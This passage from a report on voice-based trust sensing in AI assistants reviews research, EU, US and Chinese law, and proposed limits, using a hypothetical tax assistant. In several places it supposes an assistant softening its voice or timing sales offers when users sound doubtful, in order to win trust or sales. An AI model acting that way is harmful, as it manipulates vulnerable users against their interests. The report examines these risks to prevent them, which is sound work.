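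Imperfect confidence signals have a mixed record. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which showing an AI's confidence improved diagnoses. But in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the 30 responses concerned predictions with low uncertainty scores, so the scores were misleading in those cases.

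Wording and format also matter. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that people accepted fewer answers when the AI hedged but were no more accurate. A large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, increased agreement with the AI. Another format reduced users' web searches and clicks on links, perhaps because they treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. In a 301-person experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers without helping people tell right from wrong answers.

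Accurate probabilities may not be the most helpful ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people judged images of blood cells after seeing an AI's probabilities. Their own judgements became better calibrated only if they had seen the AI's original output, which was worse calibrated and more cautious than the corrected version. A tax company couldn't use this effect honestly, because it would have to understate how often its assistant is right.

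These failures do little to support voice sensing, because even a perfect reading of the user's trust won't correct an assistant's mistaken confidence in its answer. The better argument for sensing is that people may ignore a statement every user gets, and sensing would let the assistant adapt to each person. But the assistant can also do that by asking them.

### CASELy and limits on an assistant's authority

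A designer can also try to prevent over-reliance by restricting what an assistant does. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) presents CASELy, a chatbot for students' social and emotional learning that is designed to give no advice or interpretation in its dialogue. Students write about a realistic academic situation, and the chatbot then asks one open question at a time, based only on what they wrote. It ends with a summary in their own language and does not measure their trust.

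The evidence is very weak. The pilot involved four software engineering students, three with the dialogue and one without. The three gave an average user-experience score of 1.50 and the fourth gave 0, a gap that could reflect one person's taste. Hassan and colleagues measured neither trust nor reliance, so the pilot can't show that CASELy calibrates either. They cite students' comments as evidence that it avoids false confidence, but one comment suggests the reverse, because the student said it tells you that you think correctly whether or not you do.

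CASELy also makes psychological inferences, since it scores students' writing on five social and emotional skills before the dialogue begins. A system can be intrusive even if it doesn't estimate trust.

A tax assistant has to give answers to be useful, but it could limit its authority when filing a return. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users actively verify the AI's recommendations, with prompts such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" The tax assistant could ask this before filing any deduction it is unsure about, regardless of how the user's voice sounds.

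### What the voice adds

Most experiments on trust and voice can't test the fourth premise. Gauder and colleagues' classifier, for example, reached 76% accuracy using sound, but that result doesn't show how much sound adds to the information in words or behaviour.

Li compared how well voice and words predict trust. In a simulated space station, 24 people ran an air-cleaning system with advice from a spoken assistant called Bucky. Its recommendations were always right in one condition and right 20% of the time in the other. After each task, Bucky asked people about their experience and its performance, and they filled in the trust survey. Li trained models to predict the survey scores from 810 replies and tested them on people left out of the training.

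| Information used | Variation in trust explained |
|---|---|
| Words | 34% |
| Sound | 32% |
| Both | 71% |

This is the best evidence that the voice adds something, but the study was small and its method limited what could be learned from the words. The automatic transcripts were only about 70% accurate, and Li analysed them mainly with word counts and lists of positive and negative words. A current language model would probably extract more information from a good transcript, leaving less for the voice to add. Li also discarded replies with no recognised emotional words, although tone might matter most in those.

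Bucky had also asked people about its performance, so the study doesn't show what can be inferred from a voice when people haven't been asked. Li also didn't test whether sound adds anything to behaviour or to the assistant's own record. People rated their trust at 5.78 out of 7 on average with the reliable Bucky and 4.37 with the unreliable one. Based on these averages and their spread, the version someone used would explain roughly a quarter of the variation in trust ratings, without any data about the user.

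Studies of related states are less encouraging. In *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?*, Chowdhury (2026) used recordings of 53 pairs of people doing nine tasks over Zoom to predict how demanding they found each task. Predictions from words and turn-taking scored 0.519 for how rushed people felt, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding pitch, loudness and other vocal measurements changed this to 0.517. Adding them raised the score for mental demand only from 0.334 to 0.343.

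The vocal measurements had seemed fairly consistent when people repeated similar tasks, but that consistency vanished once Chowdhury adjusted for how each person usually sounded, because the measurements had mainly identified the speaker. However, averages over a whole task could miss a brief hesitation. Predictions based on people's words had a weakness too. Their score for how rushed people felt fell from 0.545 to 0.009 when Chowdhury trained on other tasks and tested on social conversations.

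*GroupAffect-4* (2026) tried to predict trust within groups of four people from a combination of audio, pupil size, physiological signals and personality. It scored 0.562, where 0.5 is chance, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were only ten groups. Liu and colleagues got more promising results with simulated customers, but the outcome they studied wasn't trust.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. The voice may improve an estimate of trust, but no published study appears to show that it improves reliance when an assistant already uses the less intrusive means. The company wants to use the more intrusive signal, so it should have to supply that evidence.

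### The best cases for using the voice

A user whose hands shake too much to type needs a spoken assistant, but not necessarily one that analyses tone, because they can answer a question aloud. In a task such as preparing a tax return, there is usually time to ask one. The case for analysing tone is stronger when people can't stop to answer. Li gives space missions and autonomous driving as examples. If a car is about to hand control back to its driver, a hesitant reply might be the only sign of confusion available in time.

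Unspoken doubt is the harder case for the necessity argument. Research reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) links a speaker's confidence to faster, louder speech with fewer and shorter pauses, although findings on pitch conflict. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) classified how certain speakers were from the sound of their speech, and did better when they also measured the sound around the phrase causing the uncertainty. Their models could also predict which phrase that was. A tax assistant with this ability could explain "principal place of business" to someone who stumbled over it. That would be useful, but a person can be unsure of a phrase without distrusting the assistant.

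Some users will never say they don't believe an answer. The assistant can ask "Shall I show you the rule, or go on?" so that they can ask for more without criticising it. To add anything, voice sensing would have to help users who say "go on" but still have doubts.

The company could test this with volunteers who all get accurate confidence statements, that choice and a check before filing. One group would get nothing more. A second would get extra explanations when their voices suggested doubt, and a third would get the same number of extra explanations at random moments. Tax experts would count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected. Without the third group, the company couldn't tell whether timing the explanations by voice had helped or people had just benefited from more explanation.

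## What the law requires

Even if that experiment showed that timing explanations based on users' voices helped them, the law where those users live would determine whether the tax company may offer the feature and what it must tell them. The EU explicitly regulates emotion recognition. American law mostly covers voice analysis through older rules on identifying people and intercepting calls. Chinese regulators have proposed requiring some AI services to assess their users' emotions.

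### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data.

Measurements of a voice count as biometric data under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list voice among the behavioural characteristics that can yield such data. They give an example that closely resembles trust sensing, in which call-centre software evaluates customers' tone, pitch and volume to gauge their satisfaction or decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. The Commission treats this as emotion recognition even if the software isn't meant to identify the caller.

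The draft counts the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not the content of what they type. A tool such as VizTrust, which scores trust from written messages, therefore seems to fall outside the definition. A transcript of speech probably does too, unless it records how long the speaker paused.

The draft doesn't bind courts, and its wording could change. A final version is expected at the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

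#### Whether trust is an emotion or an intention

The definition doesn't mention trust. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give happiness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions. The European Commission wants the phrase "emotions or intentions" read broadly, and the draft adds that companies can't avoid the Act by calling what they detect an attitude.

On this reading, emotional trust is almost certainly covered, because it is a feeling of security. Cognitive trust is less certain, because a belief that tax software is accurate is much less like an emotion than the draft's example, an "angry attitude". A system that predicts reliance, such as whether a user will file, appears to infer an intention. The tax company would be unwise to argue that its detector measures only beliefs, because the Commission includes customer satisfaction, which is also partly a judgement.

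The Act's definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An assistant that only logged "reply slower than usual" might therefore fall outside the definition, but one that also reassured the user after every slow reply probably would not.

#### Speech-native models

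Whether a speech-native model is an emotion recognition system depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The draft guidelines apply the same test to AI companions. The Act doesn't list companions as high-risk, but they can become high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

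It would be difficult to argue that a model advertised as adapting to a speaker's expression, as Google's "affective dialog" setting is, does not have the purpose of recognizing emotions. The tax company could also give a general model that purpose by instructing it to "reply gently when the caller sounds doubtful". Emotion recognition needn't be a product's main purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a system intended primarily for transcribing meetings that can also infer emotions.

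The hardest case is a general model that learned to soften its replies to hesitant speakers without anyone intending it. On a literal reading, this isn't emotion recognition, because the Act's definition depends on the system's purpose. The matched-voice test described earlier would reveal the behaviour but not the purpose. The company's position would weaken if it ran the test, found that the softer replies sold more filings, and kept the model for that reason.

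### The duty to tell people about emotion recognition

The Act's official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires a company that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. This duty falls on the organisation using the system (the "deployer"), so the tax company can't leave it to its model's supplier.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, people must receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the system, in a form they can easily notice and understand. A sentence in terms of use that people often don't read isn't enough. The company can give the notice in writing, by an icon or aloud, so a spoken "I analyse how you sound to judge how you feel about my answers" at the start of a call should meet the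 requirement. The earlier suggestion, "I sometimes go by how you sound", may be too vague because it doesn't mention emotions.

The duty to give notice also applies when software analyses a stored recording. It extends to everyone exposed to the software, including children, so a notice given to the account holder wouldn't cover a sister who later joins a call.

The notice is narrower than the one the moral argument for disclosure supports. The Commission interprets the Act as requiring companies to tell people that the system is operating, but not why. A company could therefore say that its system recognises emotions without mentioning that a doubtful-sounding voice triggers a sales offer. European data protection law has separate requirements about purposes.

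The Commission describes the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI as a way to prevent over-reliance and let them calibrate their trust. It justifies the emotion recognition notice differently, on the grounds that such systems can intrude on privacy. This notice could also help users calibrate their trust, because a user who knows that the assistant's warm voice is a response to their doubt can discount the warmth.

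The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, even to systems that were already on the market. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National regulators do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to them. Giving the notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use legal.

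### Bans, high-risk rules and the postponed date

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For trust sensing, the main change was a delay to the high-risk rules:

| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No |
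| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |

#### Workplaces and schools

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. Inferring a customer's emotions from their voice on the same call is high-risk under the Act, but not banned.

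The tax assistant could fall under the ban without any change to its software. If an employer required staff to use it for business expenses and it scored their emotional trust from their voices, the ban would probably apply, whether or not managers saw the scores. Improving explanations is not a medical or safety reason for the scoring. The ban would probably also apply if a school used the assistant this way to teach students about tax.

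The definition of trust matters more here because of how the ban is worded. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban refers to systems that infer emotions, while the definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. An employer might therefore argue that predicting whether workers will follow an assistant's advice is allowed. That argument would be weak if the prediction came from signs of anxiety or unease in their voices.

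#### High-risk systems

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Some listed systems are exempt from this classification, for instance because they do only a narrow preparatory task, but systems that profile people are not. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences or likely behaviour. A trust estimate is such an evaluation, so the tax company is unlikely to be exempt.

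High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Accuracy could be the hardest of these to achieve, because no published trust detector has worked on short replies from ordinary users. The Commission's draft describes emotion recognition as having limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, the same weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues found in research on faces.

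These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A system launched before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so the company has a reason to launch early and then change little. The company would still have to tell people about the system.

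#### Manipulation

The manipulation ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

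These conditions make the ban much narrower than either philosophical account of manipulation discussed earlier. Suppose the assistant warms its voice when a user hesitates, and the user pays $40 for a filing service they didn't need. This could be manipulative on both accounts, but a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant. The case would be stronger if the company knew that the warmer voice led people with debts to file mistaken returns and face penalties they couldn't afford. The ban covers a technique's effects as well as its aims, so the company couldn't defend itself just by saying it never wanted anyone to be penalised.

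### Voice data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any processing of personal data, including a recording of an identifiable user and a trust estimate linked to their account. It defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The same measurements of pitch and pausing can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

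The distinction matters because the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. For the tax assistant, the classification depends on what the company does with the voice:

- Scoring doubt from the pace of a reply uses personal data, but not necessarily special-category data.
- Comparing a voice with a stored baseline to check that the speaker is the account holder and not a visitor uses biometric data for identification, which is a special category.
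- Inferring that the user has a cold, depression or dysarthria produces health data, also a special category.

A company that tries to make its trust estimates more accurate may face stricter rules. For example, it might check a user's voice for signs of illness, to rule that out as the cause of a slow reply. Detecting illness isn't emotion recognition under the AI Act, but the check would involve health data under the GDPR, so the company would generally need the user's explicit consent.

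Ordinary personal data also require a legal basis. If the company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. These conditions resemble those for morally valid consent. The company could instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to show that the analysis was necessary and that users' interests and rights didn't outweigh its own. The necessity requirement is a problem for voice sensing because the company could ask users whether they want an explanation.

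The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse that data in incompatible ways. A company that collects audio to answer a question about a deduction can't automatically use it to measure trust. Even if a user had agreed to tone analysis that triggers explanations, using the same score to time a sales offer would be a new purpose, and the company would have to justify it separately. The company must also tell users the purposes for which it processes their data, which the AI Act notice can leave out.

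### The Budapest Bank decision

The Hungarian data protection authority applied these rules to voice analysis on 8 February 2022. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, describes the case. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

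The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank used the analysis to soothe unhappy customers, and CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that it also used the results to rate the quality of staff's work and make call handling more efficient. Conformally's *Hungarian National Authority for Data Protection and the Freedom of Information* adds that customers weren't told that the bank used the analysis to retain them, so they couldn't object to it.

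The regulator found serious and lasting breaches of the GDPR. The bank hadn't told customers about the emotion analysis and had no technical means for them to object. It recognised in its own impact assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights, but it hadn't put the safeguards listed there into practice. It had relied on its legitimate interests without properly weighing them against those of its customers. The regulator also noted that the results of such software are difficult to verify and may be biased.

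Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless the analysis complied with the GDPR, and fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

The regulator found the bank's practice unlawful under the ordinary rules on legal basis, purpose, transparency and the right to object, without citing an infringement of the article on special categories of data. The tax company therefore can't defend trust sensing merely by showing that its measurements don't identify anyone.

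The regulator left open the possibility of a compliant version, so the decision isn't a general ban on emotion analysis. But the bank wanted to find dissatisfied customers and call them, which was at least as easy to defend as altering an assistant's voice to reassure them. If the tax company scored doubtful callers without telling them or letting them refuse, it would repeat the bank's main mistakes.

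### Biometric and wiretap law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition. Its best-known biometric law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers voiceprints but doesn't define them. Before collecting a voiceprint, a private company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under a 2024 amendment, repeatedly collecting the same person's voiceprint by the same method counts as one violation for damages.

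A voiceprint is usually understood as a measurement that could identify a speaker, so a voice baseline is more likely to qualify than a note that someone paused for two seconds. It is unclear exactly which measurements count. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer sued over an AI that took drive-through orders, alleging that it analysed features such as pitch, volume and duration. In 2022, a federal judge in Illinois allowed the claim to proceed because the system could plausibly have collected voiceprints, but did not decide whether it had.

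The tax company may not have to comply with the Illinois law. The law exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and federal rules count tax-preparation services among them. A company that only answered tax questions would have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that prepared returns.

The outcome of a wiretap suit depends on who is listening to the call. Federal law generally allows a party to a call to record it, or to let someone else record it, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and prohibits outsiders from secretly intercepting calls. The tax company is a party to its own calls, but a supplier that processes the audio may count as an outsider.

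Two federal rulings in California in 2025 show how this affects voice AI. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to several companies complained that a Google service transcribed and analysed their customer service calls. In February, the judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it hadn't done so. In August, the court in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* let a similar claim proceed over an AI assistant that took a customer's pizza order by phone.

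Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law, and there may have been later developments in either case. The lesson for the tax company is that if its contract lets its supplier use customers' audio to improve the supplier's own models, the company should get customers' consent before the audio reaches the supplier.

California also prohibits examining people's voiceprints or "voice stress patterns" to determine whether their statements are true or false, unless they consent in writing beforehand. A system that infers from a user's voice that they didn't mean "Okay, good" is uncomfortably close to a lie detector, even if it is meant to detect trust.

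### China's draft rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. The draft would require providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy. Providers would also have to intervene if they found that a user showed extreme emotions or addiction.

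This duty is meant to protect users from harm, not to measure whether they trust an answer. The draft would also prohibit emotionally manipulating people into unreasonable decisions and restrict the use of their conversations to train models without separate consent. The duty to detect distress would therefore not permit a provider to use what it detected to sell something.

A plain tax assistant would probably fall outside China's draft rules, but one that has a name and a personality and often comforts anxious users might not. The draft was open for public comment until 25 January 2026, so a company operating in China should rely on the final text. China's general privacy law also treats biometric and health information as sensitive and usually requires separate consent for its use.

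### What can lawfully remain undisclosed

In the EU, the GDPR requires a company that senses users' trust from their voices to tell them that it records them and why it processes the data, and the AI Act requires it to tell them that it is recognising emotions. The company can most easily be vague about how it uses its inferences. For example, it might tell users that it analyses emotion in their voices "to improve explanations and customer service" without saying that the assistant changes its tone when a user says "okay" doubtfully. A regulator could find this too vague, but neither law clearly requires the company to describe how each inference changes a reply.

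The law leaves a larger gap for speech-native models that nobody intended to recognise emotions. A company offering one must tell users that it processes their voices and, unless this is obvious, that they are talking to an AI. If the model happens to treat hesitant speakers differently, the company can argue that it has nothing more to disclose, because it is neither inferring their emotions nor processing their data for that purpose. It could argue this even if the model's replies changed as much as those of a system with a separate trust detector.

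In much of the United States, the company could disclose less. A recording warning at the start of a call would generally deal with the wiretap problem, and the company would have a good argument that the Illinois law didn't apply if its assistant measured pauses without creating a voiceprint. State privacy laws might require a general notice about the data collected. The company would run a greater risk if it made a false statement, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. If its assistant analysed tone but told a user "I only process your words", the company could be liable for deception, even though it might not have been required to mention the analysis.

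## Limits on inference, use and retention

In much of the United States, it would probably be legal for the tax company to judge a customer's trust from a single "okay", keep the score for years and use it to time a sales offer. Preventing this would take separate limits on what the company infers, how it uses the result and what it keeps.

### Existing guidance

Katirai (2023), in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, reviewed 43 works and combined five sets of guidelines containing 57 recommendations. The only theme common to all five sets was that emotion recognition should have a defined scope. Other recommendations included processing data on the user's device, letting users delete their data, and monitoring a system's actual effects on people rather than its intended ones. Only two recommendations concerned oversight. Katirai also reports worries about "ethics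 washing", in which companies adopt principles mainly for their reputation, so it matters whether outsiders can check that a company keeps to its limits.

Mohammad lists fifty considerations for developers, including who benefits from automation, whether people can delete their information and how they can contest a result. Mohammad intends the list to prompt questions and deliberately leaves open whether anyone should build these systems. The list also separates inferences about individuals from inferences about groups. The tax company could apply this distinction by comparing the average hesitation after two versions of an explanation and rewriting the worse one, without scoring individual customers.

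The engineering association IEEE publishes a voluntary standard on the subject, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014-2024). It covers the development, deployment and retirement of systems that imitate aspects of human empathy, and its stated aims include protecting users from bias, abuse and exploitation. In Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*, Bland, the working group's chair, explains that its members could not settle on one ethical framework. They instead wanted companies to explain their choices throughout a system's life, including why they picked a technology and why it suits its users. Others could later compare these claims with what happened. Bland says the group tried not to be too prescriptive, so the tax company would still have to set its own limits.

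IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) extends the standard to general-purpose AI products marketed as companions or assistants. Andrew McStay, who chairs its working group, belongs to the Emotional AI Lab, which supported the work. The lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the 29 recommendations, which include avoiding manipulation and "engagement tricks" and respecting emotional and biometric data. Such standards could also help with speech-native models. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that they can complement the law where systems respond to feelings without labelling them.

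### Limits on inference

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust estimate from a single utterance | Acting on noise | No response to a doubt expressed once | Callers sound doubtful once, and the reply should not change |
| Validation on the groups served | More false alarms for some users | Recruiting and testing many people | Researchers repeat the test with their own volunteers |
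| An "unknown" result | Forced guesses | Missing more users with real doubts | Callers use noisy lines, and the assistant should behave as usual |
| No by-product inferences | Exposing illness or identity | No way to rule out a cold as the cause of slow speech | Auditors test what the stored measurements reveal |

The Buenos Aires classifier was most accurate with roughly 60 to 90 seconds of speech, so a minimum of 60 seconds would be a reasonable starting point. However, a user who mostly says "Okay, good" might never reach it, and an estimate based on that much speech can't show which answer the user doubted.

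Validation takes far more people than the 19 speakers behind the 76% figure. A company would need about 280 people in each group to measure 76% accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with one judgement per person (1.96² × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.05²). It might prefer to exclude groups it hasn't tested, such as people with dysarthria, but then it would have to find out who they are. Katirai reports a similar objection from Ferraro, that limiting emotion recognition to "fully capable" people would require them to disclose medical information. Letting users turn the inference off without giving a reason avoids this disclosure.

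Letting the detector return "unknown" can make its flags more accurate, but it then misses more distrustful users. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 users distrust the assistant. Suppose the detector returns "unknown" for 70% of both trusting and distrustful users and is right about 90% of the rest. It correctly flags 27 distrustful users and wrongly flags 27 trusting ones, so half its flags are correct, compared with 26% before, and it misses 73 distrustful users instead of 24. The assistant must treat "unknown" as no information. If it treated "unknown" as mild distrust, people whose unusual voices or bad microphones often led to that result would keep getting extra explanations.

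By-product inferences are harder to prevent, because measurements can contain information that nobody has tried to extract. In the German phone study, Koch and colleagues calculated up to 6,373 measurements per recording. The Buenos Aires classifier did as well with three measurements as with 16. The tax company could keep only those three and store them as differences from the user's own average, which should remove much of what pitch reveals about sex. An auditor could then train a model to predict sex, age or illness from the stored data, to check whether the data still revealed them.

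### Limits on use

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only explanations and how the assistant states uncertainty | Reassurance without reasons | No calming tone for anxious users | Compare replies to the same words in doubtful and confident voices |
| No use for sales, advertising, pricing or engagement | Offers timed to moments of weakness | Lost revenue | Compare offers and prices in the same way, and inspect company records |
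| Equal readiness to lower trust | Persuasion in one direction | Fewer filings and some needless doubt | Callers sound sure of doubtful answers, and auditors count the warnings |

The assistant may change when and how fully it discusses uncertainty, but not the accuracy figure it gives. If it is right 80% of the time, it must not tell a doubtful user 95% or a confident user 60%.

Bland explains that sales are a particular danger because a system that connects guesses about emotion to a sale is likely to drift towards marketing to people when they are tired, vulnerable or lonely, even if nobody designed it to. Matched recordings could reveal a $40 offer that appears only after a hesitant reply, but they would not show that a company had used thousands of trust estimates to choose a single sales script, because every caller would hear the same one. To detect that, an auditor would need records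 of what data the sales team used.

An auditor can also measure whether an assistant is as ready to warn overconfident callers as it is to reassure doubtful ones. Suppose 100 callers sound doubtful about right answers and another 100 sound sure of wrong ones. An assistant that explains itself to 60 of the doubtful callers but warns only 10 of the confident ones is mostly persuading callers to trust it. Because current detectors are designed to detect distrust and can't identify misplaced confidence, the company would have to meet this limit by warning every caller when an answer is uncertain.

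### Limits on retention

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the voice on the user's device | Leaks and reuse of recordings | More work for the device | Monitor what the device sends |
| Delete audio and trust estimates when the session ends | A lasting record of the user's feelings | No evidence for later complaints | Inspect the app's storage and the company's servers |
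| No transfer to third parties | Uses the customer never agreed to | Fewer outside suppliers | Inspect contracts and network traffic |
| No training on trust estimates | Models that learn to win trust | Slower improvement of the detector | Inspect training records |

Katirai describes a concern about the "loss of ephemerality", meaning that a passing feeling becomes a record a company can look up later. A series of these records could also reveal depression or another mood disorder, even if each one shows only that the user sounded hesitant.

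Outsiders can learn least about whether trust estimates are used in training. If a new version of an assistant sounds warmer to doubtful users, the cause may be training on those estimates or something else.

### How well on-device processing works

In Koch and colleagues' study, ordinary phones measured voices and sent the measurements to the researchers. A trust detector could keep its measurements on the phone instead.

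Mak, Ihianle and Machado (2026), in *EmotionAI*, kept everything on one computer, including transcription, emotion recognition and the three small language models that interpreted the results. A desktop with no graphics processor took an average of 157 seconds to analyse a 118-second interview. That is too slow for conversation, though a trust detector wouldn't need three language models. *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025) describes real-time emotion recognition on a small low-power board, so speed need not be an obstacle. The paper leaves adapting the system to individual users for future work.

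Accuracy was a bigger problem for Mak and colleagues. Their classifier correctly labelled 48.8% of acted clips covering four emotions, and only 0.5% of the sad ones. A simpler model trained on clips from the same collection as the test clips labelled 71.0% correctly. Mak and colleagues' classifier had learned from a different set of recordings and would have made the same mistakes on a server, so local processing didn't cause them.

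An app can also reveal a trust estimate without sending it. If the phone requests a longer explanation only when the user sounds doubtful, the company's server can infer the doubt from the request. To avoid this, the server could send both a short and a long explanation every time and let the phone choose. A speech-native model on the company's servers can't meet the on-device limit, because it needs the audio.

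### Disguising the voice

If audio has to leave the device, voice anonymisation could make the speaker sound like someone else while keeping the words and emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared systems designed to do this. It measured privacy by the equal error rate of speaker-recognition software, which is the error rate when the software is equally likely to accept a stranger and reject the right person. At a rate of 50%, the software does no better than chance.

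The software's equal error rate was 4.6% on the original recordings. A system that transcribed the speech and read it out in a new voice raised this to 49.5%, but it removed most of the emotion. An emotion recogniser's average score across four emotions fell from 71% on the originals to 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. A system that switched randomly between two methods raised the equal error rate to 41.3% and kept emotion recognition at 47%.

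Those privacy figures depend on who is trying to identify the speaker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the best attackers cut equal error rates by 25–44%. Systems with rates above 40% fell to between 20% and 30%. The organisers have since adopted a stronger attacker for 2026. *LiveAnon* (2026), on anonymising speech as it streams, reports results against that attacker separately because they aren't comparable with earlier ones.

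A trust detector needs the timing of speech, and Tomashenko and colleagues cite evidence that timing can identify people even after anonymisation. Anonymisation also wouldn't hide a customer's doubts from the tax company, because the customer is logged in. It would be more useful for protecting recordings that volunteers let an outside auditor hear.

### The baseline conflict

Detectors work better when they can compare users with their own usual speech. But a long-term voice baseline has to outlast the session, which conflicts with deleting everything at the end. The company has three options:

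| Baseline | Advantage | Weakness | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session only | Compares speech from the same day and microphone | Treats doubt at the start as normal | Little, if the app deletes it |
| Kept on the device | Includes speech from other days | Starts again with a new phone | Someone with access to the phone |
| Kept centrally | Works on all the user's devices | Mixes different microphones | A breach, identification or signs of declining health |

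How much a stored baseline helps depends on how steady someone's speech is from day to day. Suppose a user's speaking rate has a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 0.6 syllables per second between replies, and the assistant averages ten replies to look for a change. If it compares them with the session's first four replies, the uncertainty in the difference is:

√(0.6²/10 + 0.6²/4) ≈ 0.35

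With a stored baseline of 100 replies, it is:

√(0.6²/10 + 0.6²/100) ≈ 0.20

A slowdown of 0.4 would then be twice the uncertainty instead of about equal to it, so the stored baseline would help considerably. But if the user's normal rate also varies between days, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the uncertainty with the stored baseline rises to about 0.36 and the advantage over the session baseline disappears.

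These numbers are invented, but Koch and colleagues' results suggest that day-to-day variation could matter. About two thirds of the variation in their rough measure of speaking rate was within individuals, although some of it came from noise and from the different sentences participants read. A company should therefore compare the two baselines on its own users before storing anything.

Koch and colleagues suggest using scripted sentences as a reference for how each person normally speaks. Their participants read three sentences in 4 to 12 seconds. The tax assistant could ask users to read similar sentences at the start of a long session and delete the reference afterwards. However, reading aloud differs from conversation, and some users would find it tedious.

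A session-only baseline is the best default. Users who want better estimates could choose to keep a baseline on their phone, with a button to erase it. Central storage is much harder to justify, since it mainly saves users from having to start again on a new device.

### What auditors lose when nothing is logged

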